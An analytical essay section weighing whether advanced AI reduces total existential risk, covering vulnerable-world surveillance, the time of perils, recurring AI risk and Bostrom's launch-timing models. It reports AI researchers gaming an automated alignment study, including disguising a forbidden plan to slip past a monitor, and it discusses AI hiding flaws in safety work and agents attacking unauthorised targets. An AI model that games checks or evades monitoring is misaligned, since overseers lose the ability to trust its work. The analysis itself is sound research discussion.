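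None of these estimates include breakthroughs, such as a much better battery material. AI could speed up the search for such a material, but companies would still have to test it, build factories and replace old equipment. AI can help sooner with equipment that already exists. According to RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, sensors and AI-based management could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines, possibly more than the growth in data centres' power needs to 2030.

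### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Defending Earth against asteroids mostly requires more knowledge and equipment. Astronomers need to find dangerous objects early, and AI can help them search telescope images. Governments also have good reason to cooperate, because nobody gains from an impact. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, so deflection is possible for at least some objects.

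Nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano from erupting. AI might improve eruption forecasts and help plan food supplies for the years of little sunlight that could follow. Food that grows in the dark would also save lives after a nuclear war, if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun.

Even perfect protection against natural dangers would barely change the total risk. Ord puts natural existential risk at 1 in 10,000 a century, so removing it would lower a background risk of 8% to about 7.99%. An AI that carried a 1% existential risk and only removed natural dangers would need about 10,000 years to remove as much risk as it added.

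A powerful asteroid defence could increase the danger, since a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also push one towards it. The natural risk is so small that even a slight chance of misuse could outweigh the benefit.

### Technologies nobody has invented yet

Unknown technologies matter much more on Ord's figures, because he puts the existential risk from unforeseen and other human-made dangers at about 5% for the century. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) describes how a new discovery could be dangerous even if almost nobody wanted to misuse it. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are good or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

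Making a nuclear bomb takes uranium or plutonium that is hard to produce. In his best-known example, Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead discovered how to make one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could hardly ban those materials, and sooner or later somebody would destroy a city.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments have a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has a limited ability to solve its hardest problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would cause mass destruction if they could.

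He suggests four ways to make a vulnerable world safer. Humanity could restrict technological development, reduce the number of people with dangerous motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing or create effective global governance. Policing would deal mainly with small groups, and global governance with states that have reasons to attack each other or to refuse to cooperate.

According to The Next Web (2019), Bostrom does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is making it easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and warns that relying too much on governance could do harm.

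AI could bring a black ball sooner. Suppose 1 in 1,000 major discoveries is a black ball. If humanity makes ten major discoveries a year, it can expect a black ball about once a century. If AI raises the rate to 100 a year, humanity can expect one about every ten years. Each discovery is no more likely to be dangerous than before, but governments have far less time to prepare. AI would improve the odds if it could identify dangerous research early and governments then stopped it.

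### How much surveillance protection would take

If one small group could devastate the world, police would have to stop almost every attempt. The table shows the chance of at least one successful attack in a century, assuming that attempts are independent and succeed unless police stop them.

| Share of attempts that police stop | One attempt a century on average | One a decade | One a year |
|---|---|---|---|
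| None | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

No police force has stopped 99.9% of any serious crime. To show what that might take, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones while AI watches for signs of a forbidden activity and alerts an official. AI could do most of the watching, which human watchers could not do alone. If each watched ten people for eight hours a day, monitoring eight billion people around the clock would take 2.4 billion watchers.

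The system would still make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged each of 8 billion people once every 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years, it would produce 800,000 false alarms a day. Officials would have to investigate them without missing the rare real threat.

The system would also have to cover almost every country, because a group could build its weapon wherever nobody was watching. AI can make the monitoring cheap but cannot make governments accept it. Without global agreement, cheap surveillance would give each government more power over its own citizens, and attackers could still work in countries that were not monitored.

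### The risk of permanent tyranny

A government that can detect every plot to destroy the world can also detect every plot against itself. A world government would also have no foreign rivals to overthrow it, and AI could replace the officials who might otherwise turn against it.

The break-even rule gives a rough idea of how much of this risk would be worth accepting. Suppose unknown technologies carry a 5% existential risk over the century and global surveillance would remove nine tenths of it. Surveillance would then lower total existential risk only if its chance of leading to a permanent tyranny or another existential catastrophe were below about 4.5%. If it removed only half of the risk from unknown technologies, the limit would be about 2.6%.

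The limit may be even lower, because Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover, such as the death of 15% of the world's population. If only one in five such disasters prevented recovery, a 5% chance of devastation would mean a 1% existential risk. Surveillance that removed nine tenths of that risk would still save many lives, but it would lower total existential risk only if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 0.9%.

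Bostrom treats his argument as a reason to strengthen surveillance, but one that other reasons could outweigh. People who felt oppressed by constant monitoring might become more willing to attack, which would undo some of the protection.

Narrower controls carry less risk of tyranny. When a weapon needs rare materials or specialised machines, governments can monitor those instead of people, as they already do with uranium. AI could check orders and shipments without recording anyone's private life. This would not work for a highly destructive bomb made from glass and a battery, but nobody has discovered a weapon that destructive and that easy to make.

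Waiting for proof before monitoring everyone therefore seems wiser than starting now, but it is also risky. If a black ball appeared and a monitoring system took ten years to build, even an average of one attack a decade would mean about a 63% chance of at least one attack before the system was ready. Governments could shorten that delay by preparing the system in advance, but a dictator could then use it too.

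## Whether the danger ends once safe AI exists

The models of when to launch advanced AI assume that a successful launch ends the danger permanently. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, for instance, treats success as reaching a "win-state" and ignores the possibility that some win-states are much better than others. If dangers can return after a safe launch, AI removes less risk than these models imply.

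On Ord's figures, AI adds more risk this century than it could remove, so it can lower total existential risk only if its protection lasts into later centuries.

### The time of perils

According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives long enough. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations on many planets discover science, quickly build things that could destroy them, and then either learn to set limits or perish.

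The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that the hypothesis has little support. He disputes the claim that reducing existential risk today is astronomically valuable, not the claim about AI, but both can depend on risk falling and staying low. He starts with a simple model from Ord in which the risk, *r*, is the same every century. Humanity can then expect (1 − *r*)/*r* further centuries, which is four if the risk is 20% a century and 999 if it is 0.1%.

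In this model, AI would give humanity a long future only if it cut nearly every danger, because removing one gains little while the others remain. If the total risk were 20% per century and AI removed a pandemic risk of 3 percentage points, humanity could expect 4.9 further centuries instead of four. If AI halved the total to 10%, humanity could expect nine.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows the same effect on the cost of preventing pandemics. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had considered a $250 billion programme that would cut biological risk by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and their most favourable estimate was about 13 cents per year of human life saved. When Thorstad assumed a total existential risk of 20% a century, the cost rose to about $50, because even if humanity escaped the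 pandemic, something else would probably destroy it within a few centuries.

Thorstad's other model adds a time of perils, in which risk stays at 20% a century for a while and then drops. If this period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% a century, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth about 160 centuries of human life. The same cut is worth only 1.6 centuries if the later risk is 1% a century, and three centuries if the later risk is 0.01% but the period lasts twenty centuries.

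The claim that AI lowers total risk is easier to support over a short period. An AI that halved the hazard rate for 200 years and then stopped working could still lower total risk over that period. But an argument that uses the distant future to justify a large AI risk today requires the danger to actually end.

### Wisdom, space and wealth

Thorstad asks why the risk should decline if technology causes it and is advancing rapidly. One answer is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained why this should happen soon or how much it would reduce the risk.

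Thorstad uses world unity as an example. A country with 5% of the world's people that cares only about its own citizens already has a twentieth as much reason to prevent extinction as a united world would. Uniting the world would therefore give it at most twenty times as much reason to act, and he thinks the hypothesis requires a far larger change.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, since two planets are very unlikely to suffer large impacts close together in time. But natural dangers are only a tiny part of the total risk. Thorstad doubts that colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence that controlled the Earth, or against terrorists able to send them a virus. Settling around other stars might give more protection because of the distances between them, but humanity will not spread that far for many millennia.

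Thorstad takes the argument from wealth more seriously, but he objects that risk comes from consumption in the 2020 version of Aschenbrenner's model, whereas the worst dangers come from technology. He adds that safety research can be dangerous, as with asteroid deflection, and that governments may not spend on safety as wisely as the model assumes.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model, in which wealth eventually buys safety, withstands this criticism. It does meet one of Thorstad's objections, because the hazard rate now depends directly on the level of technology. But it still assumes ideal policy, so it doesn't address his doubt about real governments.

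Even if wealth does make humanity safe, this supports the case for AI only to a limited extent. If growing wealth were going to end the danger anyway, AI would only end it sooner. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and would fall to zero in 50 years without advanced AI. The total background risk is then about 4.9%, and an AI that carried a higher risk than that would make humanity less safe however well it worked afterwards. The case for AI is strongest if Thorstad is right that wisdom, space and wealth cannot end the danger, and if AI can.

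### AI as the missing mechanism

Thorstad mentions that possibility only in a footnote, where he cites Bostrom's idea that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says the questions this idea raises are too difficult to address in one paper. One reader of Riley Harris's online summary of the paper complained that advanced AI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another replied that the idea of an aligned AI that fixes everything for ever is "severely unproven".

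*Duration of the time of perils* lists several mechanisms that the researcher Carl Shulman suggested in 2022. Aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI, along with many other dangers. AI police could also enforce a treaty against wars with weapons of mass destruction, and the same systems could keep enforcing it for billions of years. Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable state. But stability alone would not make the outcome good, since a permanent dictatorship is also stable.

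Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* breaks the AI version of the hypothesis into premises: existential risk is high now, aligned AI can deal with the other dangers, and risk then stays very low for a long time. The research group calls all its premises controversial and thinks it reasonable to give this version a low probability. If these three premises each have a 70% chance of being true and are independent, the chance that all three are true is 34%.

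### One risk or a new one with every system

AI can end the time of perils only if AI itself stops being dangerous. The first aligned superintelligence might prevent anyone from building an unsafe one, in which case humanity would take the risk only once. But the risk might also recur with every new system, everyone who copies it, and every rival who builds another.

Suppose AI poses a 10% risk if humanity takes it only once, but a 2% risk with each generation of AI if it recurs. The cumulative recurring risk exceeds the one-time risk by the sixth generation. The chance of surviving ten generations is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the total AI risk is about 18%.

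The total in the long run depends on whether each generation is safer than the one before.

| Risk per generation, starting at 2% | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 50 | If generations never end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 9.6% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 100% |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 7.9% | 12.3% | 18.1% | 18.2% |
| Halves each time | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

A recurring risk can add up to less than 10% if developers learn quickly enough, but a catastrophe will eventually happen if they stop learning.

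The table treats each generation as a separate risk, but the generations may share one large uncertainty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that today's alignment methods fail on every superintelligence, and that otherwise they never fail. The total risk is then 10% no matter how many systems people build, and surviving the first would be good evidence that the rest are safe. But a method that works on one system may fail on a much more capable one, so each large advance probably brings some new risk.

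The total risk also depends on the number of developers. If nine careful developers each launch a superintelligence with a 0.5% risk and one careless developer launches one with a 5% risk, the total is about 9.2%, and more than half of that comes from the careless developer.

Today's industry looks more like the case where the risk recurs. Several companies release new models every few months, and none has been able to stop the others. The companies whose agents attacked unauthorised targets in 2026 had years of experience with earlier models, so past success did not rule out new kinds of failure. A one-time risk becomes plausible only if one system gets powerful enough to control what everyone else builds.

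### What a guardian would need

A superintelligence that acted as a guardian against dangerous AI projects would need a large lead over its rivals. If the nearest rival were six months behind, the guardian would have six months to find every dangerous project and stop it by persuasion, sabotage or force. With a shorter lead, it would have less time for persuasion, and a rival with nuclear weapons might fight back. Knowing this, each country would also have more reason to race to build the guardian first.

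An AI guardian would have to stay aligned through every upgrade and through changes its designers never expected. If it had a 0.1% chance each year of turning dangerous, the risk over a century would be about 9.5%. A guardian that removed a background hazard of 0.1% a year would then have replaced one state risk with another of the same size. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the guardian's yearly chance of failure would have to be below about 0.007%, even if it removed every other danger.

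People would also have to accept the guardian's authority, or be unable to resist it. It would need to inspect computers in every country, which brings the same danger of permanent tyranny as worldwide surveillance. If people could vote to switch it off, they might do so and then build an unsafe AI, but without that power they would be stuck with it even if its goals turned out to be wrong.

Even if the first superintelligence is safe, it may also fail to become an effective guardian. Suppose the first superintelligence carries a 10% risk, and a safe one has a 50% chance of becoming an effective guardian. If it doesn't become one, nine more generations follow, each with a 2% risk. The total AI risk is then about 17.5%, much closer to the recurring case than to a single risk of 10%.

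Some safety researchers use the term "pivotal act" for a single decisive use of AI to make the world safer. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) quotes Yudkowsky as saying he would take a powerful AI that could perform one if its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50%. That gamble makes sense only to someone who expects a worse outcome without it. Carlsmith thinks many smaller improvements, made by many people and AI systems, could achieve the same result even if none was decisive on its own.

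### Using AI to make AI safe

Carlsmith wants people to use AI to reduce the risk from AI itself, without waiting for human researchers to make radical progress on alignment. AI could help develop safer systems, judge how dangerous a system is, and hold back development when necessary. For example, it could prove that important software has no security flaws, watch for AI systems acting on their own, or help rival countries reach an agreement each can check.

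AI already helps companies build more capable AI, and Carlsmith fears that this process will speed itself up. He wants a matching process in which today's safe systems help make their more capable successors safe. If AI speeds up capability research while humans do the safety research alone, he expects disaster unless making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy or companies show great restraint in building more capable systems.

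Carlsmith's plan works best in what he calls a sweet spot, where AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot take over, given people's precautions. This may be a good time to slow down, because AI could do safety work in the extra months. But he accepts that the sweet spot might not exist, or that progress might pass through it too quickly. Beyond it, people would have to rely on AI systems choosing not to take over. One commenter on the essay added that humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within safe limits.

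Critics think the plan to use AI for alignment research is circular. Leahy and colleagues (2024), whom Carlsmith cites, say it "has an ordering error", because people need aligned AI before they can safely use AI for this work. An untrusted system cannot settle whether its successor is trustworthy. If the system secretly wanted power, it could hide flaws in its safety work while doing excellent work on everything else.

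Carlsmith takes this seriously but does not think it rules out the plan. People can use a system they do not fully trust if they limit what it can do and check its work, much as a company can employ an accountant and still audit the accounts. This works only if the checkers can tell good work from bad.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps produce the evidence that the next one is safe. The four researchers, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, conclude that the plan could fail even if no AI tried to sabotage it.

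Experts can check a mathematical proof, but they may disagree about whether an experiment on a weak model is evidence about a much stronger one. Training also rewards AI for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly the ones reviewers miss. In most sciences, later experiments would expose these errors, but in alignment research people might discover them only after releasing a misaligned AI.

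The evidence is also hard to combine. Suppose ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a blind spot for the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs doing research to share more blind spots than human researchers do, because the AIs often have the same training data and methods.

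Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI can already do some kinds of alignment research well. They had AI researchers based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Two of the paper's three authors have ties to Anthropic.

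The AI researchers read earlier work, proposed ways to retrain small AI models, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and used the scores to choose what to try next. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on tests the AI researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose ideas. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the AI, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's method was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues note that picking the best of so many noisy scores exaggerates the AI's success.

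They also tested whether a weaker AI could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is some evidence against the strict form of the circularity objection, but the gap in ability was small and the early version had already received some alignment training. Improving a successor's score is also easier than showing that the successor is safe.

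Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that people can already measure. Researchers have no tests for failures that nobody has noticed, and half-hour experiments are too short to study dangerous behaviour that appears only over days of work. In these cases, safety might improve more slowly than capability. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

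A monitor caught the AI researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past review. None of these attempts produced a winning method. Opus 4.8 did most of the research and also confirmed the cases of cheating, so the count leaves out any cheating it tends to miss.

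The monitor read the AI researchers' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, had become harder to monitor. Such checks may therefore catch less cheating as AI improves.

How much AI can reduce its own risk depends heavily on how much of that risk people can measure. Suppose each generation carries a 2% risk and AI researchers remove three quarters of the part that tests can detect. If tests detect four fifths of the risk, the cumulative risk over ten generations falls from 18% to about 8%. If they detect only one fifth, it falls to about 16%.

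Companies would also have to use enough of their AI for safety work. 80,000 Hours, which publishes interviews about AI risk, wrote in its introduction to one recorded in October 2025 that AI companies plan to redirect resources to alignment and security, but that none has committed to using a particular share of its AI labour for this work. A company that feared losing the race might instead use nearly all its AI to build the next model, and so reach the next risk sooner and less prepared.

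## Counting ordinary deaths as well as extinction

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. Some defenders of early AI count these deaths among the dangers it would remove, because a superintelligence might cure every disease and reverse ageing. If they are right, each year of delay leads to tens of millions of preventable deaths, even if nothing threatens humanity as a whole.

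Ordinary deaths are not an existential catastrophe. Everyone alive in 1850 has died, and humanity is still here. Counting these deaths changes the question from whether humanity will survive to how long people now alive can expect to live, and advanced AI could improve one while worsening the other.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom takes up the second question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that without superintelligence, people now alive would live another 40 years on average. He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average.

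If a launch kills everyone with probability *q*, the average remaining life is (1 − *q*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as *q* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves hard to reverse, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The break-even rule for humanity's survival is much stricter. Even if AI removed a background risk of 8%, its own risk would have to be below 8%. An AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone would raise total existential risk from 8% to 50%, but it would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 700. The two tests give opposite answers for any AI risk between 8% and 97%, which includes Ord's estimate of 10%.

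Bostrom's limit also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only a tenth of people do and the rest still have 40 years left, the average remaining life after a safe launch is 176 years and the limit falls to about 77%. The model also omits the possibility, raised by a commenter on Bostrom's paper, that AI could leave many people in permanent servitude, which they might consider worse than death.

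### How long to wait

Bostrom then lets AI risk fall as safety research advances. Waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die before it happens. His assumptions imply that the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to

***q* at launch = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + λ)**

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ is the rate after a safe launch (1/1,400), and λ is the rate at which AI risk falls. This formula is nearly the same as the earlier timing rule, δ/(δ + λ), but it uses a person's chance of dying instead of the chance that something destroys humanity. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, a person's chance of dying is 25 times higher, so Bostrom's version allows far more AI risk.

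The table compares the two rules when AI risk starts at 20%. The first column gives the share of the remaining AI risk that each year of research removes.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Counting deaths of people now alive: launch at | Wait | Counting only humanity's survival: launch at | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 9% | 79 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 0.14% | 7 years |
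| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 0.04% | 2.7 years |

In Bostrom's model, both slow and fast safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is slow, a year of waiting lowers AI risk from 20% to only 19.8%, while 2.5% of people die. If progress is very fast, most of the risk is gone within a year or two, so there is little reason to wait longer. The best wait is usually longest when progress is between these extremes. With a starting risk of 50%, it is zero if AI risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%. Slow progress justifies a long wait only when the starting risk is extreme, such as 95%, where the best wait is about 31 years if risk falls by 1% a year.

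However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, but the actual rate of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million, or less than 0.8% of the population. Most people now alive are decades from death, so most of the deaths would come later than the model assumes. At today's actual death rate, with AI risk falling by 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk under the formula is about 6% instead of 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the wait would then be roughly a decade instead of eight months.

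### Discounting, better lives and caution

Some people care less about years in the distant future. If they discount future years by 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. This discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk for a launch that must happen now or never from 97% to about 44%. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, it also lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years.

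If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the limit rises again to about 72%, and in the same example launching at once is best. When the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left, so Bostrom also allows for risk aversion by making each extra year of life worth slightly less than the one before. With this change, a 3% discount rate and a doubled quality of life, the best wait is 1.1 years if launching now would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. If that chance starts at 50%, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 21%. So even with risk aversion, the best time to launch can carry about twice the AI risk that Ord estimates.

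### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

In another model, Bostrom quantifies the burst of safety progress he expects just after AGI becomes possible. In one scenario, AI risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years after that, and then 2% a year. The risk roughly halves in the first 16 months. If it starts at 20%, the best pause lasts about 16 months, because further research would reduce the risk too slowly to make up for the deaths during a longer wait.

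In Bostrom's model, developers who could reach AGI at once instead of in five years should usually do so and then pause before launching it. With a starting risk of 20%, they would launch after 1.3 years, or 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also finds that developers do better if they end the pause based on safety test results rather than on a date fixed in advance.

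This plan is dangerous if competition makes the pause impossible. Developers who hurry and then launch immediately take the full 20% risk instead of about 10%. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading companies have short leads, so one of them would have little time to pause alone. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Why the old and the young disagree

If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable AI risk is similar at any age. It is about 96% for someone with 60 years left to live and over 99% for someone with eight.

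The best launch date depends much more on age. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone, so they lose almost nothing by waiting another year for a safer launch. But if AI risk is falling by 10% a year, a very old person with a 10% yearly chance of dying would do best to accept any AI risk up to about 48%.

Sick people are in a similar position to the old, and Bostrom thinks poor people also have less to lose and more to gain. He concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. An early launch that helps these people can still be a bad choice for the young, who would lose the most years if it went wrong.

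### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom leaves the survival of future generations to later work. They were central to his *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which he now summarises as showing that even very long delays can be justified if they lower existential risk.

If humanity could last another billion years after surviving the arrival of AI, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point adds 10 million years to its expected future. Even a delay of a million years would be worthwhile for that gain. The argument depends on existential risk later falling low enough for humanity to last that long, which Thorstad doubts. If it does fall that low, people who count future generations equally should wait for almost any improvement in safety.

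Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for leaving these generations out. He thinks Bostrom could escape blame for a reckless recommendation by saying that he was only exploring one perspective, and that Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish that perspective first. Replying to similar comments on his paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, though it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live.

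Even a little concern for future people makes the best launch date much later. One commenter reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20%, falling by 10% a year, the best wait before launch rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from about 1,120 years to 1,008, while the chance of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. Every launch date in Bostrom's basic table became at least four years later.

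Another commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked extinction for a slim chance of immortality. If ten generations had each taken a 50% risk of extinction, humanity would have had about a 0.1% chance of surviving them all. Bostrom could answer that earlier generations had no realistic way to end ageing, but the example shows why life expectancy alone is a poor guide to what each generation owes the next.

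### What people want and who decides

Häggström also argues that life expectancy is not what most people care about. He expects that most would find absurd an offer of a thousand-year life in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, though this is a guess without survey data behind it. People may also want their children to outlive them or their culture to continue, and some do not want to live for centuries.

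Bostrom thinks concerns for family members roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a grandson might want an earlier one for her sake. This argument does not cover a wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died. Some evidence suggests that this wish is weaker than Häggström supposes. A commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

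Häggström also demands consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he suggests that nobody should build superintelligence without the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's comparison with surgery fails on this point because a patient accepts the risk for themselves, whereas launching superintelligence imposes it on everyone, including children and people who have refused.

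In the comments, Bostrom replied that working out the consequences of a decision is useful regardless of who should make it, and that the actual process will probably be far from ideal. His reply defends the calculation, but it does not give anyone the right to act on it. A ban would also bind people who had not agreed to it, such as a dying patient who wanted to take the gamble. A vote would not remove that conflict, but it would at least prevent a few companies from deciding for everyone.

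### Killing most people so that a few live longer

Bostrom notes that *q* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. One commenter pointed out that a launch would then pass the test even if the AI were certain to kill 97% of people, as long as it gave each survivor 1,400 more years. The average for everyone alive before the launch would be 42 more years, slightly above the 40 they have now.

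The commenter argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse than the first case, because in the first case the survivors could have descendants. Anyone who cares about future generations and rejects the first should therefore reject the second too.

Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He said deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that some people would object to such unequal outcomes. The moral distinction is less convincing when a company chooses to launch a system it knows might kill everyone. And under Bostrom's more elaborate models, large risks are still acceptable, including the 21% in the earlier example.

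### Living longer without superintelligence

The case for hurrying is much weaker if people can live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then lead to about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years would now, and in the meantime safety research might make AI risk very small.

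One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough against ageing is without superintelligence, although Bostrom admits that one could greatly change the best launch date. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason to pause late instead of early. He gave no probability, so his results mostly describe a world in which superintelligence is the only way to live much longer.

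Other commenters suggested preserving people's brains after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thought there was at least a "somewhat decent chance" that existing methods already preserve people well enough. But hardly anyone uses them, so they do little to reduce the harm of delay for most people.

Even if most ordinary deaths ended, a long pause would not always be justified in Bostrom's model. In the scenario where the best pause was 1.3 years at a starting risk of 20%, it is still 1.3 years after the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400. People in this scenario discount the future by 3% a year, so they are still impatient for a better life. If they discount it by 1.5%, the best pause is 5.1 years.

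### Wealth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones separates the value of greater wealth from the value of longer lives. He considers a society choosing how many years to run an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction.

According to his simplest model, people should run the AI until the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption equals the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 a person, so the first ratio is now about six. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, people should stop when it reaches ten.

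As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the result depends on γ, or how quickly extra consumption loses value.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the extinction risk is instead 2% a year, the stopping point is five. Today's value is already six, so people should not run the AI at all. Jones chose both risks only as illustrations. Counting future generations does not change the answer in this model, because they would share the wealth if humanity survived and lose their lives if it did not.

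When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth has a limited value. With Jones's numbers and a γ of 2, unlimited wealth would be worth a one-time extinction risk of at most about 14%. But doubling everyone's remaining years at today's living standards could be worth a risk of up to 50%, if people value every year equally. Jones finds that the tolerable risk rises sharply if AI also reduces mortality. Bostrom's high limits also come mostly from much longer lives, so anyone who doubts that AI would extend life that much has far less reason to accept a large risk.

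Jones's basic model does not include the possibility that a pause could make AI safer. Houlden's 2024 extension adds it and, after a correction to its code in August 2025, finds some cases in which a pause is best.

### Spending more to make AI safe

Concern for people now alive can also be a reason to spend heavily on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000.

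His main example assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1% after ten years. Spending on AI safety can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's national output would achieve half of the possible reduction. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of its output every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

The calculation gives no weight to future generations. If people also value a future population the same size as today's, the best share rises to 29.5%.

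The least certain input is how much spending would reduce the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations with a range of values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. When future generations weren't counted, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations. These were mostly cases where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

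If safety spending works, it lowers AI risk without delaying new medicines. Old people who want an early launch and young people who want a safer one could therefore both support it.
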